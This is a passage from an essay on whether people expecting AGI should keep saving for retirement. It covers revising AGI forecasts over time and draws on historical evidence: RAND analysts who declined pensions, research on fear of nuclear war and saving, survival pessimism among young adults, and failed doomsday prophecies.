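| If AGI hasn't arrived by | Chance that savings matter (q) |
|---|---|
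| 2026 | 0.55 |
| 2031 | 0.61 |
| 2036 | 0.71 |
| 2040 | 0.84 |

Contributions should therefore rise again in steps. Suppose the 35-year-old contributes $7,800 a year until 2036 and then has $147,000 in the account. With q at 0.71, the life-cycle model used earlier still gives a yearly contribution of $7,800 if γ is 1, but about $9,700 if γ is 2 and $11,700 if γ is 3. Other news could offset the effect of time passing, in which case the saver should record what the news was and how much it changed the forecast.

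A threat to the saver's job makes saving more urgent, because the salary and the employer match will both stop if they lose it. Someone whose employer has begun replacing their colleagues with AI should first fill their cash reserve, then raise their 401(k) contributions while they still can. People who stopped saving because they were already rich should reconsider if their wealth falls. This applies especially to those whose wealth is mostly shares in AI companies, which could fall if AGI comes late.

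People should also restore their contributions if q rises for any other reason, for example because governments make clear that they won't tax the gains from AI. If q falls, perhaps because a government has begun paying everybody a generous income, they have reason to cut further. Much of the news about AI hardly affects q for a 35-year-old. If they move their expected date for AGI from 2031 to 2028, they still expect it decades before they retire. An annual review is probably enough unless their job or wealth changes.

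A saver who isn't revising honestly will often keep moving the deadline. In 2026 they expect AGI by 2031, in 2031 they expect it by 2036, and each time they put off saving for another five years. They can check for this by recording how far away their median date is at every review. If it is always five years away, they aren't treating the passing years as evidence. Good forecasts that give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years would miss three times in a row only one time in eight. For forecasts of 90%, the chance would be one in a thousand.

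Changing a forecast isn't a failure in itself. Kokotajlo's median went from two and a half years away in January 2025 to five years away in January 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its AGI medians about a year and a half earlier and listed the evidence, including a higher estimate of how quickly AI is learning to complete long coding tasks. The group has published dated explanations that anyone can check, and a private saver can keep the same kind of record in a few lines a year.

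Mowshowitz suggests that people whose confident predictions fail should ask how they became so confident, and whether their actions made sense given what they believed. If a saver gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving before retirement and stopped contributing entirely, the forecast may have been reasonable, but giving up their employer's match was still a mistake.

The 35-year-old can make it easier to resume saving by arranging it before they stop. Many 401(k) plans can raise contributions automatically each year, so the 35-year-old could schedule the increases now and cancel them if AGI arrives.

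## Earlier savers who expected a catastrophe

Both sides of the argument point to earlier people who had to decide how much to save for a future they didn't expect to see. Gwern cited analysts at the RAND Corporation to suggest that giving up saving does little harm, while sceptics mention the followers of failed prophets. The evidence about RAND is thin, but economists have studied how ordinary Americans saved when they feared nuclear war.

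### Two RAND analysts who declined a pension

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, became a strategic analyst at RAND in 1959, according to *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, a page on his website. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he writes that he and the economist Alain Enthoven chose not to join RAND's generous retirement plan. Both were in their late twenties, and neither expected to live long enough to collect.

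This is Ellsberg's account of two people's decisions, published almost sixty years later. People retelling it have applied it to RAND's researchers in general. Ellsberg doesn't claim that, and he would presumably have mentioned it if most of the staff had declined the plan.

They were afraid partly because RAND's analysts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles fast enough to destroy America's bombers in a surprise attack. It had only four such missiles in 1960–61. Ellsberg soon had other reasons to be afraid. He found that subordinates of the American and Soviet leaders might be able to start a nuclear war by themselves. Ellsberg (2009) recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in 1961 that an American first strike would kill about 600 million people.

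Even so, the two men needed a very gloomy forecast to justify turning down the plan. Suppose the plan came with a match like the 35-year-old's, and a state pension would have replaced 40% of their pay. By the earlier formula, a 28-year-old should refuse only if the chance of reaching 65 without a nuclear war is below 27% when risk aversion (γ) is 1, or below 4% when it is 3. For the chance to be that low, the risk of war would have to average about 3.5% a year for 37 years in the first case, and about 8% in the second.

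Neither man seems to have suffered for the decision. Enthoven left RAND for the Pentagon in 1960, became an assistant secretary of defense, and was later a Stanford professor known for his ideas on health insurance. Ellsberg was tried for the leak, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1973. Ellsberg never stopped worrying about nuclear war, and at 87 he was still proposing ways to dismantle the arsenals in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*. He died in 2023 at 92.

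But Enthoven spent only about four years at RAND, and as a Stanford professor he had other ways to pay for old age. Ellsberg spent about eight years there, over two periods. Their example supports Gwern's claim that skilled people can skip a few years of saving when young and recover. We can't infer much from it about someone who saves nothing for thirty years, or whose profession loses its value in the meantime.

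### Fear of nuclear war and American saving

Many Americans shared the analysts' fear to some degree. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, cite Gallup polls on the chance of a world war within ten years. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance at 50% or higher, but by 1989 that share had fallen to 29%.

The economist Joel Slemrod had already looked for the effect of such fears on saving across the whole economy. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard equation for the American saving rate after the Second World War. In some tests he used the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, and in others he counted press coverage of nuclear war. In every test, private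 saving was lower when the threat seemed greater, and the effect was large and statistically significant.

Slemrod didn't regard these tests as conclusive, and there are good reasons for caution. The editors moved the clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so anything else that changed slowly over those decades, such as pensions, taxes or the age of the population, could look like an effect of fear. The clock also reflects the editors' opinion, not the savers'. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the most frightening fortnight of the Cold War.

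Slemrod compared rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) and found that people saved less where more of them thought a world war was likely. The private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in the share of people who thought so.

That figure is too large to take literally. If a tenth of the population stopped saving altogether in a country that saves 10% of its income, the saving rate would fall by only about one point. The estimate must therefore reflect something more, perhaps that everyone in such countries is more anxious, or that the countries differ in ways the equation leaves out. The estimate also implies that the fall from 52% to 29% in the Gallup polls should have raised the US saving rate by about nine points, but American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than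 in 1983.

The life-cycle model predicts a much smaller effect. Suppose the 52% had no pensions and all halved their estimate of the chance that they would need retirement savings. They would then have saved 33% less if γ is 1 and 12% less if γ is 3. Total retirement saving would have fallen by 6% to 17%, which is hard to distinguish from changes with other causes.

The best of this evidence compares individuals in the same economy. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 in a paper later published in the *American Economic Review*. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also tended to have reduced their saving, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The pattern remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological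 differences.

This still doesn't prove that the fear caused the low saving. Someone short of money may be gloomy about everything, and psychological questions are unlikely to capture that completely. The timing also makes the results harder to interpret, because a recession began and Iraq invaded Kuwait between the two surveys.

Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, then used decades of polls on whether the public expected nuclear war, rather than relying on the Doomsday Clock alone. In much of the period from 1948 to 1993, though not all of it, saving was lower when expectations of war were higher. Together, the studies suggest that fear of nuclear war probably reduced saving, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

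### Young people who underestimate their survival

People can also be too pessimistic about ordinary death, and researchers can test this by comparing people's beliefs with official mortality tables. For *YOLO* (2019), Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle surveyed about 4,500 Americans. Young adults underestimated their chances of living through the next few years, while people past retirement age overestimated theirs.

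Heimer and colleagues asked people aged 28, 38 and so on up to 78 to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely they were to live another one, two, five or ten years. In an example from an early version of the paper, a 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of surviving for five years but believes it is 92.8%, so he thinks he is twelve times as likely to die in that time as he really is. If he expected that risk to stay the same until he was 65, he would give himself about a 58% chance of living that long, close to the 35-year-old's estimate of 0.545 for the chance that savings matter (q).

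When Heimer and colleagues used these beliefs instead of the official figures in a life-cycle model, the average person reached retirement with 26% less savings. For the 35-year-old who contributes $13,000 a year, a shortfall of that size would reduce the balance at 65 from $1.12 million to about $830,000. The error in any one year is small, but it affects every decision about saving for decades.

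The 26% comes from a simulation and depends on how the researchers built the model. In an earlier version, Heimer and colleagues got 10%. The survey answers are more direct evidence. Pessimistic people were more likely to save nothing or to lean heavily on credit cards, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and how well people understood numbers and finance. The link between survival beliefs and saving was at least as strong as the link between financial literacy and saving. The researchers don't claim that this proves cause and effect.

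It is also unclear how literally to take the percentages. The average 28-year-old woman in the survey expected to live to 84, only two years less than official projections, which is hard to reconcile with a great fear of dying soon. Some respondents may have struggled to express a tiny risk on a slider. The researchers point out that engineering graduate students make similar errors, so trouble with numbers can't be the whole explanation.

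The researchers found that young people gave a lot of weight to rare but vivid dangers such as plane crashes and animal attacks, and those who gave them the most weight were the most pessimistic. Someone who reads about AI catastrophe every day could overestimate its likelihood for the same reason. The researchers also gave half of the respondents the correct survival figures, but this didn't change their beliefs much.

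Heimer and colleagues can call a 28-year-old too pessimistic because official mortality tables are based on millions of past deaths. No such table exists for AGI, so a saver who puts q at 0.545 may be badly wrong, but nobody can confirm that by looking it up.

### Prophecies with a date

Followers of Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, expected the end of the world to begin on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered them a choice between a small payment immediately and a larger one in four weeks, when they expected to have no use for money (*The economics of faith*, 2016).

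Nearly all of them took $5 immediately, even when they could have had $500 after the date. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but no longer say when, received the same offer and needed only a modest amount extra to wait.

The choice measures q over four weeks. Anyone who prefers $5 now to $500 later, and doesn't urgently need the $5, must think the chance of being able to use the later money is below about 1%, so the followers apparently believed what they said.

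The experiment was small, however, and accepting the $500 would have meant admitting doubt to a researcher. Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people want to have, following Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. A follower who thinks salvation depends on believing has a reason to refuse the $500 even if they privately have some doubts. The study therefore can't fully distinguish followers who were certain from those who were determined not to waver.

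Fox wrote that same year that the Singularity Institute's staff had no retirement plans, which he took as a sign of sincerity. The prophecy experiment supports this reasoning, since giving up money is better evidence of belief than talk, but it also shows that sincerity has little to do with accuracy. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, had spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements for the date and was standing in Times Square when it passed.

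A 2017 bet about AI was a milder version of the experiment. The economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Doubling in thirteen years is a real interest rate of about 5.5%, only slightly more than the 35-year-old expects from shares. So a person could accept Caplan's money without being at all sure of doom, whereas taking the $5 made sense only for people who were nearly certain.

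The Adventists in the experiment belonged to a church that grew out of an earlier failed prophecy. William Miller, a farmer from upstate New York, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of people believed him. Some closed their shops, left crops in the fields or gave away their belongings, which left them with less to live on that winter.

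In *The Midnight Cry* (1944), the Adventist editor Francis Nichol examined records from the time and rejected the popular tale that the Millerites had waited in white robes. He was defending the founders of his own church, but later historians have mostly agreed with him on this. It is hard to establish how many Millerites ruined themselves, because their neighbours enjoyed exaggerating and their descendants preferred to play it down.

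The failure of these prophecies is weak evidence against forecasts of AGI. Camping and the Millerites based their predictions on scripture and had no way to check before the date whether they were on track. AGI forecasters can be wrong too, but they argue from measurements such as the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and most spread their probability over decades. The prophecies are more relevant to people who are nearly certain of a date. Someone who has emptied their pension because they are 99% sure of doom by 2030 is in much the same financial position as Fitzpatrick, however good their reasons are.

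### Who is left to tell the story

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to cite it. People today would therefore find that every such prediction had failed, however great the past dangers had been.

How much this matters depends on how many people the catastrophe would have killed. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought the chance of a nuclear war by 1990 was equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If they reached 1990 without a war, their confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 64% under the ordinary rules of probability. If the war would have killed everyone, some philosophers argue that their confidence should stay at 50%, because they couldn't have lived to observe anything else. Others reply that a peaceful 1990 was still more likely under the lower risk, so living to see one is evidence for the lower figure.

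The dispute hardly matters for a war like the one the Joint Chiefs described. They estimated 600 million deaths, about a fifth of the people then alive, so most people would have survived to remember the war. Even the philosophers who discount one's own survival as evidence would then allow the saver to reach 62%. That figure falls back to nearly 50% if smoke from burning cities would have ruined harvests and starved almost everybody, as Ellsberg came to believe.

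A more ordinary kind of selection also affects which stories about savers get told. Adventist histories tell of Leonard Hastings, a New Hampshire farmer who left his potatoes in the ground in 1844 to show his faith. When he dug them up in November, they had escaped the rot that spoiled his neighbours' crop, and he sold them at a high price. People repeat the story because it ended well. Ellsberg's pension gets attention for a similar reason, since he became famous and lived to 92. An unknown analyst who declined the pension plan and ended up poor would probably not have written a memoir, so the fact that Gwern hadn't heard of one is weak evidence that there were none.

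In some catastrophes that most people survived, spenders did better than savers. The German hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out savings held in marks, so people who had spent their money on furniture were left with more than those who had kept it in the bank. Owners of houses and shares also came through better than people with bank deposits. A 35-year-old who fears upheaval more than extinction might learn more from this than from any failed prophecy, because what people owned mattered as much as how much they had saved.

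The survivorship problem also applies to only part of an AGI forecast. In the worked example, the 70% chance that AGI arrives before the saver is 65 consists of a 21% chance that it causes extinction and a 49% chance that the saver lives to see it. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2056, the saver will have the same sort of evidence against their forecast that Camping's followers had on 22 May.
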